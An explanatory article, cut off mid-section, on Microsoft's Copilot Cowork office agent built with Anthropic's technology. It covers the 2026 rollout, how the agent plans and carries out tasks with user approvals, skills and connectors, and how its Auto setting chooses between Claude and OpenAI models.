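# Copilot Cowork: Microsoft's office agent built on Anthropic's Claude technology

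## What is Copilot Cowork, and what did Microsoft announce in March 2026?

Copilot Cowork is an AI agent that works inside Microsoft 365, Microsoft's subscription package of office software. A user describes the result they want in ordinary language, and the agent plans and carries out the steps. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026) lists sending emails, scheduling meetings, creating documents and posting in Teams among the actions the agent takes after the user approves them. Microsoft announced the product on 9 March 2026 and built it on technology from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Microsoft usually shortens the name to Cowork, but Anthropic has a separate, earlier product called Claude Cowork.

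### Chatbots, agents and harnesses

Microsoft 365 consists of Word for documents, Excel for spreadsheets, PowerPoint for slides, Outlook for email and calendars, Teams for chat and meetings, and OneDrive and SharePoint for storing files. Each organisation that subscribes has its own separated area of Microsoft's cloud, called a tenant, which holds its accounts, data and settings. The customer base is very large: Nadella and Spataro (2024), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, put it at more than 400 million people. (Satya Nadella is Microsoft's chief executive; Jared Spataro runs marketing for its workplace AI.)

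Microsoft announced Microsoft 365 Copilot, the paid AI assistant for this software, in March 2023. In March 2026 it cost 30 dollars per user per month on top of a business subscription, according to VentureBeat (2026). The licence covers a chat window, help inside each of the main applications, and a few ready-made agents for jobs such as research and data analysis.

For much of its history, Copilot worked mainly as a chatbot. Someone who asks a chatbot to sort out a crowded week gets advice, or perhaps a message to paste into an email. An agent can open the calendar, find the meetings that clash, propose changes and then make them. Both may use the same language model, but an agent runs it in a loop. The model picks an action, software performs it, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next action until the task is done.

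Copilot's ordinary chat and Cowork overlap in practice. By the March announcement, chat could already schedule a meeting, and Microsoft was adding the ability to send an email. Cowork is for work that needs many such actions, in several applications, over minutes or hours.

A model cannot run that loop alone, because it only produces output for other software to interpret. The software around it is called the agentic harness. *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic's AI* (Kahn, 2026) describes the harness as the system that lets a model use other software tools, together with the guardrails on how it functions. A harness is separate from the model it runs and from the data it can reach, so two companies can use the same harness and still sell different products.

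Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. It can read, edit and create files in folders that the user opens to it. *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent* (Willison, 2026) dates its release to 12 January 2026. Anthropic pitched it as "Claude Code for the rest of your work", referring to its agent for programmers. At first it was available only to Mac users on plans costing 100 or 200 dollars a month. Subscribers on the 20-dollar plan got it four days later, and a Windows version followed on 10 February, according to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026).

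### The announcement of 9 March

Less than a month after that Windows release, Microsoft published two posts. *Copilot Cowork*, by Charles Lamanna, then president of business applications and agents, introduced the product. Spataro's companion post, *Powering Frontier Transformation with Copilot and agents* (2026), placed Cowork in "Wave 3" of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft calls a large batch of Copilot updates a "wave"; Wave 2 came in September 2024.

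Besides Cowork, Wave 3 let Copilot edit a document or spreadsheet from start to finish inside Word and Excel. Microsoft had called this feature "Agent Mode" during testing but dropped the name, and it planned to add the feature to PowerPoint and Outlook over the following months. Users could also create files directly from a chat, and early-access customers could use Claude alongside OpenAI's models in Copilot's main chat window. On the same day, Microsoft announced prices and a 1 May release date for Agent 365 and Microsoft 365 E7. Agent 365 is a product for registering and governing an organisation's AI agents, and Microsoft 365 E7 is a subscription bundle that includes both Copilot and Agent 365.

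Cowork handles broader tasks than the new editing features, though both make Copilot act and both can produce a finished spreadsheet. Copilot in Excel works on the spreadsheet the user has open. Cowork starts from an outcome, finds the relevant files, messages and calendar entries, and may produce several documents in different applications. Lamanna said it helps Copilot "take action, not just chat". Cowork turns the request into a plan and carries it out in the background, while the user can check progress, change course, pause the work or approve proposed changes. Microsoft said that a user could easily have a dozen such tasks running at once.

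Lamanna's post gave four demonstrations:

- For a crowded calendar, Cowork reviews the user's Outlook schedule, asks what the user wants to prioritise, and flags conflicts and low-value meetings. After approval it accepts, declines or moves meetings and adds blocks of time for focused work.
- For a customer meeting, it gathers material from emails, earlier meetings and files, then produces a briefing document, supporting analysis and a slide deck. It also books preparation time and drafts a status email to the customer.
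- For research on a company, it collects earnings reports, filings with the US securities regulator, analyst commentary and news. The user gets a summary ready to email, a longer memo with citations, and an Excel workbook with labelled tabs.
- For a product launch, it builds a comparison of competitors in Excel, a document setting out the product's value and a pitch deck for customers, and can outline milestones and who is responsible for each.

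Three of the four demonstrations mostly produce files, and a person can correct a weak slide before anyone else sees it. In the calendar demonstration, a colleague receives the refusal once Cowork declines a meeting, so a mistake does more harm and the approval step matters more. All four are Microsoft's own illustrations of what the product is for. Microsoft gave no success rates and no comparison with the time a person would need, so they are poor evidence of how well the agent did the work in March.

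### What came from Anthropic

Microsoft said briefly in its own posts that it had worked closely with Anthropic and had "integrated the technology behind Claude Cowork" into Microsoft 365 Copilot, which could mean the model, the harness or both. Spataro was more specific in an interview with Kahn, saying that Copilot Cowork used Claude for its reasoning and the same agentic harness as Claude Cowork. Microsoft therefore adopted a working agent design along with the model, a bigger step than adding Claude to a menu of models.

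Claude Cowork, as Anthropic launched it, runs on the user's own computer, but Microsoft runs Copilot Cowork in its cloud, within the customer's tenant. A task can therefore continue after the user shuts the laptop, and the organisation's existing permissions and policies apply to it. Microsoft also connected the agent to Work IQ, its layer for finding relevant context in a user's emails, files, meetings and chats.

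"We actually don't work locally, and that's a feature, not a bug," Spataro told Kahn. That is reasonable for companies that keep their documents in SharePoint. But Cowork cannot open files stored on the user's device, according to the August edition of Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* (2026), so people who keep their files on a laptop have to upload them first.

Copilot Cowork's advantage in data access was larger in March than it later became. Spataro said that Anthropic's product lacked access to cloud-based company data, and VentureBeat wrote that Claude Cowork "simply cannot access" the full body of a user's Microsoft 365 data. By June, however, Microsoft was comparing its product's costs with those of Claude Cowork with a Microsoft 365 connector, an add-on that lets Anthropic's agent reach the same kind of data. Copilot Cowork was still more closely integrated with Microsoft 365,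 and administrators could govern it with controls they already used.

VentureBeat reported that some commentators on X thought Microsoft was playing catch-up. Spataro did not really dispute that Anthropic came first. He told Kahn that Anthropic had demonstrated the value of these abilities and shown what they could look like in practice, while "Microsoft is all about commercialization."

### From research preview to general release

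Few customers could use Copilot Cowork on the day Microsoft announced it. Access widened in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Stage | Who could use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | Research preview | A limited set of customers testing it with Microsoft |
| 30 March | Frontier program | Holders of a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence whose organisation had joined the program |
| 16 June | General availability | Microsoft 365 Copilot customers worldwide, once an administrator had switched it on |
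| By August | Preview for personal accounts | Individuals with an eligible Microsoft 365 subscription |

Microsoft's Frontier program gives customers early access to unfinished Copilot features. It is separate from the Frontier Suite, another name for the E7 bundle, and customers did not have to buy the bundle to try Cowork. The same announcement covered both, and they are easy to confuse. Kahn's report, for example, said the preview would come through the "Frontier Worker product suite".

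Microsoft's notice to administrators on 30 March, *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* (2026), set other conditions. Organisations had to allow agents built by Microsoft and accept Anthropic as a subprocessor, meaning a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. Cowork worked only in English. For organisations in the European Union, it was off unless an administrator enabled it, because of Microsoft's commitments on keeping European data in Europe. Users who qualified installed it from the agent store in the Copilot app. Capital Group, an investment manager, already had access by then. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork* post of the same day says the firm had used it for planning, scheduling and preparing executive reviews.

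The Frontier stage lasted eleven weeks. Microsoft announced Cowork's release as a finished commercial product on 16 June in *Copilot Cowork is now generally available*. During the preview, Cowork was on for eligible organisations outside the EU unless they opted out. From 16 June it was off everywhere until an administrator turned it on and decided who could use it. Microsoft also began charging for Cowork by use that day, on top of the Copilot licence, so turning it on automatically could have left customers with unexpected bills.

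Some parts of Cowork did not leave testing in June. Web browsing through Microsoft's Edge browser, for example, remained a Frontier feature. Cowork is generally available, but Microsoft still tests many of its newer functions with Frontier customers first. Claims about what Cowork can do therefore need a date, and often a note of which customers had the function.

The version for personal accounts has fewer features. It can create documents, handle email and calendars, research topics and manage files in OneDrive, but it cannot post in Teams, search an organisation's people and files, or work in SharePoint. In August, Microsoft's support page still described it as a preview whose features and usage limits might change.

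### Cowork among Microsoft's other Copilot products

In June, Cowork sat behind a switch next to the chat window in the Copilot app. Microsoft rearranged the whole app three months later, on 25 September. The redesign followed a push to merge what Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents*, called a sprawling collection of Copilot products, one that critics said had left customers confused. The new app has three sections, Home, Code and Autopilot, and Cowork belongs to the first. At Ignite, Microsoft's conference for business customers, Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, set out how far each had got by 17 November:

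- Home is the app's starting point, where Chat and Cowork come together, and is generally available.
- Chat answers questions, looks up information and drafts text.
- Cowork takes a whole task of many steps and returns the finished work.
- Code builds apps, dashboards and automations from a plain-language description, and Microsoft expected to make it generally available within weeks.
- Autopilot, previously called Scout, is an always-on agent to which the user gives a name, a role and a goal, and it began reaching Frontier customers on the day of the announcement.

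In Home, users no longer need to decide in advance whether a request is a question or a task. They type it into one box, and a routing feature called Auto may suggest moving a more complex request from Chat to Cowork. If the user agrees, Copilot transfers it.

The boundary with Autopilot is less obvious, since Cowork also runs in the cloud while its user is away and can repeat a job on a schedule, such as a briefing every morning at nine. But a person has to set each Cowork task, including recurring ones, while Autopilot has a standing role with its own identity, memory and workspace. Millward (2026) reports in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* that Autopilot can watch channels, follow up on threads and return to projects without a prompt. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘A new OS for work’* that colleagues can also mention it in Teams and Outlook as they would a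 person.

Cowork and Code overlap because both can build apps. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) announced that Cowork could now do this, for example by making a permanent version of a tracker that a team remakes every week. Code is the dedicated tool for building apps and shares its underlying technology with GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers. An office worker who wants a simple dashboard could reasonably start in either.

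They differed more clearly in availability than in function. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026), an independent count published the day after the announcements, found that only 76 of 215 new features were generally available, and most of those were for Microsoft's Azure cloud platform, not its office applications. Home was one of the office features that were generally available. Code and Autopilot still required Frontier membership, an extra licence or both, so Cowork was the only one of the three agents that Microsoft had released to business customers in general.

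## How does Copilot Cowork carry out a task?

Suppose a sales manager asks Cowork, "Prepare me for Thursday's customer meeting." Cowork divides the request into steps, searches the manager's Microsoft 365 account for relevant material, writes the documents, and asks before it sends anything. Microsoft's *Application card*, a June 2026 document on how the product works and its limitations, describes a similar sequence. The manager can watch the work and correct it at every stage, though some mistakes are much easier to catch early.

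### One request from start to finish

The manager can type or dictate the request. A message can hold up to 250,000 characters, according to Microsoft's June manual, which is enough for a long report. The manager can also attach files from OneDrive, SharePoint or Teams, upload others from a computer, and point Cowork to particular people, emails, chats or meetings. The short request above would work, but Microsoft recommends stating the recipients, format and expected result. Here, the manager would specify the customer, the length of the briefing and the recipient of the follow-up email.

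Cowork then makes a plan. The steps would probably resemble those in Microsoft's launch demonstration of a customer meeting, from collecting the history with the customer to drafting a status email. According to *Explore how Cowork works*, Microsoft's training unit for users, Cowork starts on the steps as soon as it has worked them out. Users approve particular actions, not the whole plan, so a manager with two customer meetings on Thursday might not notice that Cowork has picked the wrong one until the early updates appear. If Cowork recognises that the request is ambiguous, it asks a question and suggests a few answers. The manager can pick one, type a different answer or skip the question. If the manager skips it, Cowork continues with the information it already has.

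As it works, Cowork posts short updates in the conversation, such as "Searching OneDrive". A panel on the right shows a progress bar, a log of the steps, the input and output files, and the skills in use. The log doesn't list some background operations, such as running scripts, as separate steps. The manager can send another message at any time, such as a request to leave out pricing, and Cowork adjusts its approach when it reaches that message. The manager can also pause Cowork, either after it finishes the current step or partway through it. Cancelling clears the task.

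Cowork uses Work IQ to find the history with the customer. An ordinary search looks for the words in a query, but Work IQ also uses signals about how people work, including whom they collaborate with and what they have been doing recently. It could therefore rank a proposal that the manager's team edited last week above a three-year-old one with the customer's name in the title. Spataro argued in November that giving a model access to everything is not enough, because the hard part is deciding what matters for the task. That seems right, but he gave no figures for how accurately Work IQ decides this.

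Work IQ searches only what the manager already has permission to open. Microsoft warns that Cowork may produce inaccurate information when the organisation's records are incomplete or out of date. If the current price list is in a colleague's private folder, the briefing may quote last year's prices. The manager has to check for this, because the side panel's input folder is for files the user supplied and does not list everything Cowork read.

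When a step needs a particular kind of work, Cowork loads a skill, a set of instructions for doing that work. It shows a message such as "Preparing to compose emails" and adds the skill's name to the side panel. The customer meeting would probably need the Meetings, Word, PowerPoint, Calendar Management and Email skills.

The skill contains instructions for the work, and the model then acts through tool calls. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request for the harness to carry out, for example to create a calendar event with a certain title, time and list of attendees. Users rarely see the raw requests, but when one needs approval, the "Show parameters" button displays its technical details.

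Cowork saves the finished briefing, analysis and slides to the manager's OneDrive. They also appear in the side panel, where the manager can preview them or download them all at once. According to Microsoft's December product page, Cowork keeps the version history of the Office files it edits, so a user can go back to an earlier version if an edit goes wrong. *(Co)work in Progress* (ilyagrebnov, 2026), Microsoft's log of new features, records that Cowork has also been able to build presentations from a company's official PowerPoint templates since the June release.

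Cowork can write a new document without approval, but it pauses before actions Microsoft counts as sensitive, such as sending an email or scheduling a meeting. A dialog shows the manager what Cowork is about to do, often with a full preview. The manager can approve the action once, approve it along with similar actions for the rest of the conversation, approve several waiting actions together, or cancel it. If the manager cancels an action, Cowork skips it and continues with the rest of the task.

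If the manager is away from the screen, the task waits with the status "Needs user input". Cowork can work for hours without supervision, but an unanswered question about a calendar entry may delay any steps that depend on the answer.

At the end, the manager reviews the files and can ask for changes in the same conversation, even days later. Microsoft advises users to treat everything Cowork writes as a draft, including the status email, which goes out only if the manager decides to send it.

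### Built-in and custom skills

In September, Microsoft listed fourteen built-in skills. Most cover familiar office work:

- documents: Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF
- messages: Email and Communications, the second for announcements and status updates
- time and meetings: Scheduling, Calendar Management, Meetings and Daily Briefing
- finding things out: Enterprise Search and Deep Research

The other two are Adaptive Cards, which puts interactive panels into the conversation, and App, which builds small applications.

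Users can add skills of their own. Each custom skill is a text file called SKILL.md, in its own folder in the user's OneDrive. The file starts with a name and a short description in a simple format called YAML, and the instructions follow in ordinary sentences. The sales manager's might look like this:

```
---
name: Customer meeting brief
description: Writes a two-page brief before a meeting with an existing customer.
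---
Read the notes from our last three meetings with the customer.
List every promise we made and whether we kept it.
Put unresolved complaints first. Leave out prices.
```

Cowork looks for these files at the start of each session and loads one when it is relevant to the conversation. A precise description helps, because one that only mentions "customers" could apply to much of a sales manager's work. Each file can be up to 1 MB and can come with up to 20 supporting files, such as reference documents or scripts, totalling up to 10 MB.

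Each user can have up to 50 custom skills. The limit was 20 during the Frontier stage, according to Vesa Nopanen, who writes a blog about Microsoft's workplace software. Nopanen built a skill for preparing training sessions. It has Cowork research specified sources, then draft the slides, live demonstration materials and a presenter's script. Nopanen, who is an enthusiastic user, found the first drafts clearly good, though never final. With a custom skill like this, the user still edits the result but no longer has to explain the same preferences every time.

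In June, Microsoft said that Cowork kept context within a conversation but not from one conversation to the next, which makes skills more important. Unless the manager puts "leave out prices" into a skill, they may have to repeat the instruction before every meeting.

Users can write the skill file themselves or describe the skill in chat and let Cowork draft it. They can also upload existing skills and share them with colleagues. When the owner edits a shared skill, everyone who has it gets the change, which is convenient when a procedure changes but also spreads a bad edit quickly. Microsoft does not check custom skills, so the people who write and share them are responsible for doing so.

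### Plugins and connectors

Much of what a sales manager needs to know about a customer may be stored outside Microsoft 365, in a sales database or an accounting system. Cowork reaches these systems through connectors, some of which only read data while others can also change it. For the Thursday meeting, a read-only connector would let Cowork include the customer's open orders in the briefing. A connector that can change data would let it update the customer's record afterwards.

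A plugin is a package of skills, connectors or both. Users install plugins from Microsoft's store, and administrators can install them for everyone or limit which ones users can install. At the June release, the store had nine plugins from outside companies, including the legal AI company Harvey, the rating agency Moody's and the online whiteboard Miro. In November, Microsoft announced a plugin for Salesforce, a widely used sales database, with more than 38 ready-made skills. It also updated the plugins for its own Dynamics 365 business software, which include more than 100 skills. These counts indicate the plugins' range, but each skill is a set of instructions whose quality depends on who wrote it.

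Copilot Cowork shares its origin with Anthropic's Claude Cowork, and companies can upload plugins they built for that product. Microsoft converts the plugins automatically, including any connectors that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to other software.

A converted plugin may behave differently. Petersen (2026), in *Teaching Your AI Coworker*, found that both products use SKILL.md files with the same kind of header and pick up skills automatically. But they differed in what a skill could do, where it was stored and how reliably it started when it should. A company moving its plugins across would need to test them again.

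### Scheduled and event-driven tasks

The sales manager could also schedule a regular briefing, for instance by asking for one every Monday that covers the week's customer meetings. Cowork creates the schedule from that request, and the manager can edit, pause or delete it later. When activating the schedule, the manager can wait for the first scheduled run or start one immediately and watch. Starting immediately is safer for a new schedule because the manager can see which approvals it needs. In June, each user could have up to five scheduled prompts.

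Users can set up event-driven tasks, which Cowork starts in response to an email, a Teams message or a meeting. They can narrow the trigger by sender, mention, keyword, topic or event name. Braintree, a reseller of Microsoft software, dates the feature to July. In one example from ilyagrebnov, the task starts when a customer writes about renewing a contract. Cowork summarises the thread, gathers the deal terms and account history, compares several possible offers in Excel and drafts a reply. According to *What is New in Copilot Cowork*, a Microsoft post from October, events in other companies' software can also start a task, and the maker of each plugin decides which events can do so.

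By default, Cowork prepares its response to an event and waits for approval. For each trigger, the user decides how much Cowork can do on its own. More freedom saves time, but a badly chosen keyword could then set off a string of unwanted actions before anyone notices. Braintree advises starting with one trigger for something the user already handles manually and checking the first few runs.

Cowork can also suggest tasks. Since 17 November, Frontier customers have seen recommendations below the message box, such as preparing for tomorrow's customer call. Work IQ bases these on their email, meetings and chats. Cowork starts a suggested task only when the user selects it.

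### Browser use through Edge

Cowork can use Microsoft's Edge browser for systems that have no connector, such as an expenses site or a supplier's billing portal that offers only a web page. It opens a hidden tab on the user's computer and uses the sign-ins the user already has. Microsoft says passwords and cookies stay on the device.

The user normally follows this work in the conversation without seeing the tab. Cowork asks in the chat for missing information, such as which company card paid for a trip, and shows an approval card before it submits personal data or changes something. It brings the tab to the front when only a person can continue, for example to solve a CAPTCHA, enter a security code or sign in again. If the user closes the tab or the computer goes to sleep, Cowork pauses the task, and the user can later ask it to continue.

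Browser use is off until an administrator enables it. It works in Cowork's web version in Edge, but not in the desktop or mobile apps. Microsoft moved it from Frontier to general release by 24 August, although *Copilot Cowork browser use* (Nopanen, 2026) still called it a preview four days later. Nopanen asked Cowork to create a new agent in Agent Builder, a Microsoft web tool, from a written specification. Cowork filled in the details and connected the right data sources, but some repeat attempts failed, including one in which it could not find the correct source. These few runs by one person suggest that Cowork is less dependable on an unfamiliar website with many steps than with a connector, but they cannot establish a failure rate.

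Nopanen's bigger complaint was that browser use works only during an active browser session, so Cowork cannot use it in scheduled or background tasks. If the sales manager's Monday briefing needs a figure from a supplier's website, Cowork can complete the other steps, but someone has to be at the computer for that step.

### Apps and parallel subagents

A briefing is out of date soon after the meeting, so if the manager keeps asking for the same list of promises to customers, Cowork can turn it into an app that the whole team uses. The manager describes what the app should do, refines it in the conversation, then publishes and shares it. Microsoft offered app building only to Frontier customers in early September, but it was generally available by 17 November.

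An app needs a computer to run on, access to data and rules about who can open it. Microsoft's hosting service, the Copilot Managed Runtime, runs the app within the organisation's tenant and lists it for administrators alongside the others. In *Copilot Managed Runtime for Apps, Agents & Workflows*, Microsoft also invites customers to use the service for software they build with other tools. Without such a service, a department could easily come to rely on a small app made by one salesperson while nobody in IT knows it exists.

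In June, Cowork carried out the steps of a plan one after another. In November, Microsoft announced that Cowork could split a complex task among subagents, which are separate agents that work on different parts at the same time, and then combine their results. The feature is part of the Auto setting, which also picks the model for each subagent. Frontier customers got the feature first.

Microsoft gives the example of comparing competitors, with subagents researching all of them in parallel. This suits subagents well because research on one company does not depend on research on another. Subagents would help less with the customer meeting. They could read the emails, the meeting notes and the sales records at the same time, but Cowork cannot sensibly write the slides until the content of the briefing is settled.

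### Cloud or computer: the comparison with Claude Cowork

Spataro had a product to sell, but his "feature, not a bug" argument for running Cowork in the cloud, rather than on the user's computer, where Claude Cowork runs, makes sense for a task like the customer meeting. The manager's emails, Teams messages and shared files are already on Microsoft's servers. The manager can start the briefing on a phone and continue the same conversation at a desk. If the connection drops, Cowork keeps working and preserves its progress, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*. Spataro also told Kahn that running Anthropic's product across a large company raised security concerns.

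His argument is weaker when the files are stored on the user's own computer. Someone who wants to sort a folder of 3,000 photographs, or combine dozens of large files from a laboratory instrument, gains little from a cloud agent and has to upload everything first, whereas Claude Cowork can work on the files directly on the computer.

Because Claude Cowork works on the user's device, it also depends on that device. In April, Graduate School USA's *Understanding Claude Cowork's Limitations* noted that the agent had no memory between sessions and that tasks were affected when the app closed or the computer slept. Zilliz, a database company, wrote in the same month that users needed to keep the desktop app open and could not start a task on a laptop and finish it on a phone. Claude Cowork was about three months old then. These limitations come from Anthropic's initial design, and later versions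 may have reduced them.

The two products have also become more alike. Claude Cowork gained a Microsoft 365 connector, and in June Microsoft gave Copilot Cowork a browser feature that runs on the user's computer and works only while that computer is awake. Spataro had said three months earlier that "We actually don't work locally", which was no longer quite true.

Microsoft is now giving Copilot on Windows more access to the PC. Nová's *Copilot toho zvládne víc, poradí si i s místními soubory* reported in October that Copilot would gain access to local files within months on Copilot+ PCs, Microsoft's class of Windows computers for AI. TecStudio's *Copilot do Windows 11 vai organizar arquivos locais após autorização do usuário* (2026) described a November demonstration in which Copilot organised local files after the user gave permission. At Ignite, Microsoft also said that Copilot on Windows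 could use information on the PC and take actions there. Microsoft announced these abilities for Copilot on Windows without mentioning Cowork, so they are not evidence that Cowork can now open a local folder.

### Documented limits

Several of Cowork's limits changed within months of its release:

| Area | Position in June 2026 | Later changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files on the user's computer | No direct access, so users upload them | Microsoft repeated the limit in August; the local features it announced in November are for Copilot on Windows |
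| Websites | Browser use for Frontier customers | General release by 24 August, still only through an active Edge session |
| Starting a task | On request or on a schedule | Also in response to events, from July |
| Building apps | Not among the built-in skills | Frontier feature in early September, general release by 17 November |
| Order of work | One step after another | Parallel subagents for Frontier customers from 17 November |

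Microsoft's June documents list other limits. Cowork accepts attached files only if they are smaller than 200 MB, which could exclude a long video recording of a customer meeting. It can move files and create folders in OneDrive and SharePoint, but it cannot delete files or folders there. For a clean-up task, it could gather apparent duplicates in one folder for the user to delete. Cowork can delete emails, however, according to Microsoft's September overview.

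Cowork also cannot read encrypted or rights-protected files, even when the user can. Rights protection restricts what people may do with a document, such as copying or printing it. Companies tend to protect their most sensitive documents this way. If the customer's contract is protected, Cowork has to prepare the briefing without it, and the result may look complete to someone who does not know the contract is missing.

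Microsoft's broadest warning is that long tasks whose steps depend on one another may not always finish as expected. Part of the reason is that an early mistake affects everything after it. If Cowork chooses the wrong Thursday meeting, it may produce a good briefing, slides and email for the wrong customer. Subagents do not prevent this, because they all start from the same mistake. The easiest way for the manager to catch it is to pause Cowork after it has gathered its material and check the customer's name before it starts writing.

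## Which AI models do the work?

In March 2026, Claude did all the reasoning in Copilot Cowork. By November the product could also use OpenAI's models, and a setting called Auto normally chose which model to use. Microsoft had also promised a cheaper model of its own, Cowork 1, but there was no sign of its release.

### From one supplier to two

Microsoft advertised a choice of models before Cowork offered models from more than one supplier. At the launch, Lamanna spoke of a "multi-model advantage" that let Copilot send work to the most suitable model, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Pushes Copilot Into Action Mode With Cowork* (2026). That was true of Copilot as a whole, which also used OpenAI's models, but every model Microsoft named for Cowork during the preview came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the quick model for everyday tasks, and Claude Opus was for longer or harder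 ones. Frontier customers got Opus 4.7 and then Opus 4.8 before the general release, as ilyagrebnov records in the release log.

Microsoft added OpenAI's models to Cowork in June. *Microsoft's Copilot Cowork Gets Model Choice Plus Usage-Based Billing* (Foley, 2026) reports that Nadella had let slip in an interview at Build, Microsoft's developer conference, that Cowork would support GPT. On 16 June, Microsoft released Cowork to all customers with Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, and also gave Frontier customers GPT-5.5. The first OpenAI model that every Cowork customer could use was an image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0, which left testing that day and makes slide graphics and illustrations.

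Microsoft has since added models from both companies:

| Date in 2026 | Added from Anthropic | Added from OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 March to mid-June (Frontier preview) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | None |
| 16 June (general release) | None new; Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 opened to all customers | GPT-5.5 for Frontier customers; ChatGPT Images 2.0 for all |
| By 24 August | None listed | GPT-5.6 family |
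| By 23 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol |
| By 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol |

The September row comes from *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot* (rquickenden, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog. The November row comes from a post in which Microsoft said it had added all three models within the past week. The list probably has gaps. Microsoft's post also announced a fast mode for Claude Opus and for GPT-6.1 Sol, so Microsoft must have added GPT-6.1 Sol to Cowork at some point without much notice.

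When the GPT-5.6 models arrived, Microsoft said that it and OpenAI had tuned them for office work and made them the "preferred model" for Microsoft 365 Copilot. That label covers the whole Copilot family, so it doesn't show that Cowork gave most of its tasks to OpenAI's models. ilyagrebnov gives no figures for how Cowork's tasks were divided between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Microsoft's documents have sometimes lagged behind these changes. The application card from June lists only Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, while the manual page on choosing a model, also from June, lists Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A compliance officer who read only the card would have concluded that Cowork used only Anthropic's models. The list of models inside the product is a better guide.

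### How Auto chooses a model

That list is called the model picker, and its default setting is Auto. Users can select a particular model instead, and Cowork keeps the selection on that device until they change it. In June, Microsoft recommended Opus for complex, high-stakes work, Sonnet for drafting and quick lookups, and GPT-5.5 for long texts and citations. A label in the conversation shows which model wrote each response. Administrators can switch off individual models, which removes them from the list for everyone in the organisation.

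The June picker also had a mode called "Sonnet + Opus Advisor", in which Sonnet did the main work and Opus then reviewed the result for accuracy and completeness. The user had to decide when a task needed both models, and both came from Anthropic. In November, Microsoft extended Auto to combine models, including models from different suppliers.

When the model picker is set to Auto, Copilot Cowork chooses a model to suit the request. Microsoft published a rough guide in June that matched Anthropic's models to visual work such as PowerPoint and OpenAI's to in-depth research with citations. At first, Auto could only choose between Claude models for most customers, because GPT-5.5 was limited to the Frontier program. Microsoft's November announcements did not update the guide, and both companies' models have changed since June.

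Auto then sets the reasoning effort. At high effort, a model works through more intermediate steps before it answers, which takes longer and uses more credits. Cowork first let users set the effort level themselves in August. The release log lists five levels (Light, Medium, High, Extra High and Max), with Medium as the default. DeltaPulse's *Microsoft Copilot* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's 25 August notice to administrators, lists only the first three, so some customers may have had fewer options.

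A fixed level of effort suits some steps better than others. Finding the time of Thursday's meeting needs little reasoning, while working out why the customer's orders have fallen may need a lot. Since November, Auto has been able to adjust the effort at every step, and the manager can still set it by hand. Spataro said the aim was to balance quality, speed and cost, with more power when it is needed.

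When Auto splits a complex task among subagents, those subagents can use models from different suppliers. If Auto still followed the June division, an OpenAI model might research the customer's market while a Claude model built the slides. Microsoft did not explain how Auto combines the results. Combining them could be difficult because, for example, two subagents may find different revenue figures for the same company, and a model then has to detect the conflict and select one.

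Frontier customers got effort adjustment first, as they did with subagents. Auto saves users from following a list of models that changes every few weeks. Microsoft gave no test results comparing Auto with a single strong model used throughout, and it is still unknown whether Auto chooses better than an experienced user would.

### Microsoft-Decision-1.1

Auto uses a separate decision model, Microsoft-Decision-1.1, to help decide how much effort each step needs. Software gives the model a situation and a fixed set of options, and the model returns a probability for each option rather than writing text.

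If the question is how much effort a step needs, the answer for the lookup of Thursday's meeting might be 90% Light, 8% Medium and 2% High. (These numbers are invented.) For the analysis of falling orders, High would get most of the probability. The software then acts on the probabilities, in the simplest case by taking the most likely option.

The probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that answers rated at 80% are right about 80% of the time. Developers can then have their software act automatically when the probability is above a set threshold and ask for a review otherwise. In *Introducing Microsoft-Decision-1.1*, Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a customer who writes, "I was charged twice for my subscription." The decision model can send the message to billing rather than technical support before anything drafts a reply.

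A large language model could make the same decisions, but it would be slow and expensive because an agent may make hundreds of them in one piece of work. The agent often has to wait for one decision before it can start the next step, so an extra tenth of a second on each of 20 decisions in a row adds two seconds. *Microsoft-Decision-1* (Jaloza, 2026) reports that the first version of the model, released on 9 October, was 35 times quicker than GPT-6 Sol in Microsoft's tests. Version 1.1 is more than twice as fast as the first. Developers pay 4.2 cents per million tokens (fragments of words) that they send to it and nothing for its answers, so a hundred decisions based on 5,000 tokens each would cost about two cents.

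Microsoft built both versions from other companies' open models. It made the first by further training Qwen3.5-9B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and planned to move it soon to other models, including Microsoft's own and OpenAI's. It based version 1.1 on Google's Gemma 4 26B A4. As the name indicates, the Gemma model has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion at a time, which probably helps explain why it is faster than the smaller Qwen model. So when a Frontier customer leaves Cowork on Auto, a model derived from Google's may help set how much reasoning a Claude or GPT model does.

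In Microsoft's evaluation, version 1.1 averaged 78.8% accuracy across 102 benchmarks and came first in seven of nine categories. The benchmarks contained more than 385,000 questions that Microsoft had kept out of the training data. They measure decisions in general, so the error rate on the steps of a Cowork task could be higher or lower than one in five. Many mistakes about effort would do little harm, such as wasting some time and credits on a simple lookup. Too little effort on a contract is worse, because the manager may get a shallow analysis that looks finished.

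Microsoft's November post on Cowork mentions the decision model only in connection with effort. Microsoft sells the model for routing, among other uses, so it may well help choose between Claude and GPT too, but the post attributes that choice to Auto in general.

### Cowork 1, the model Microsoft promised in June

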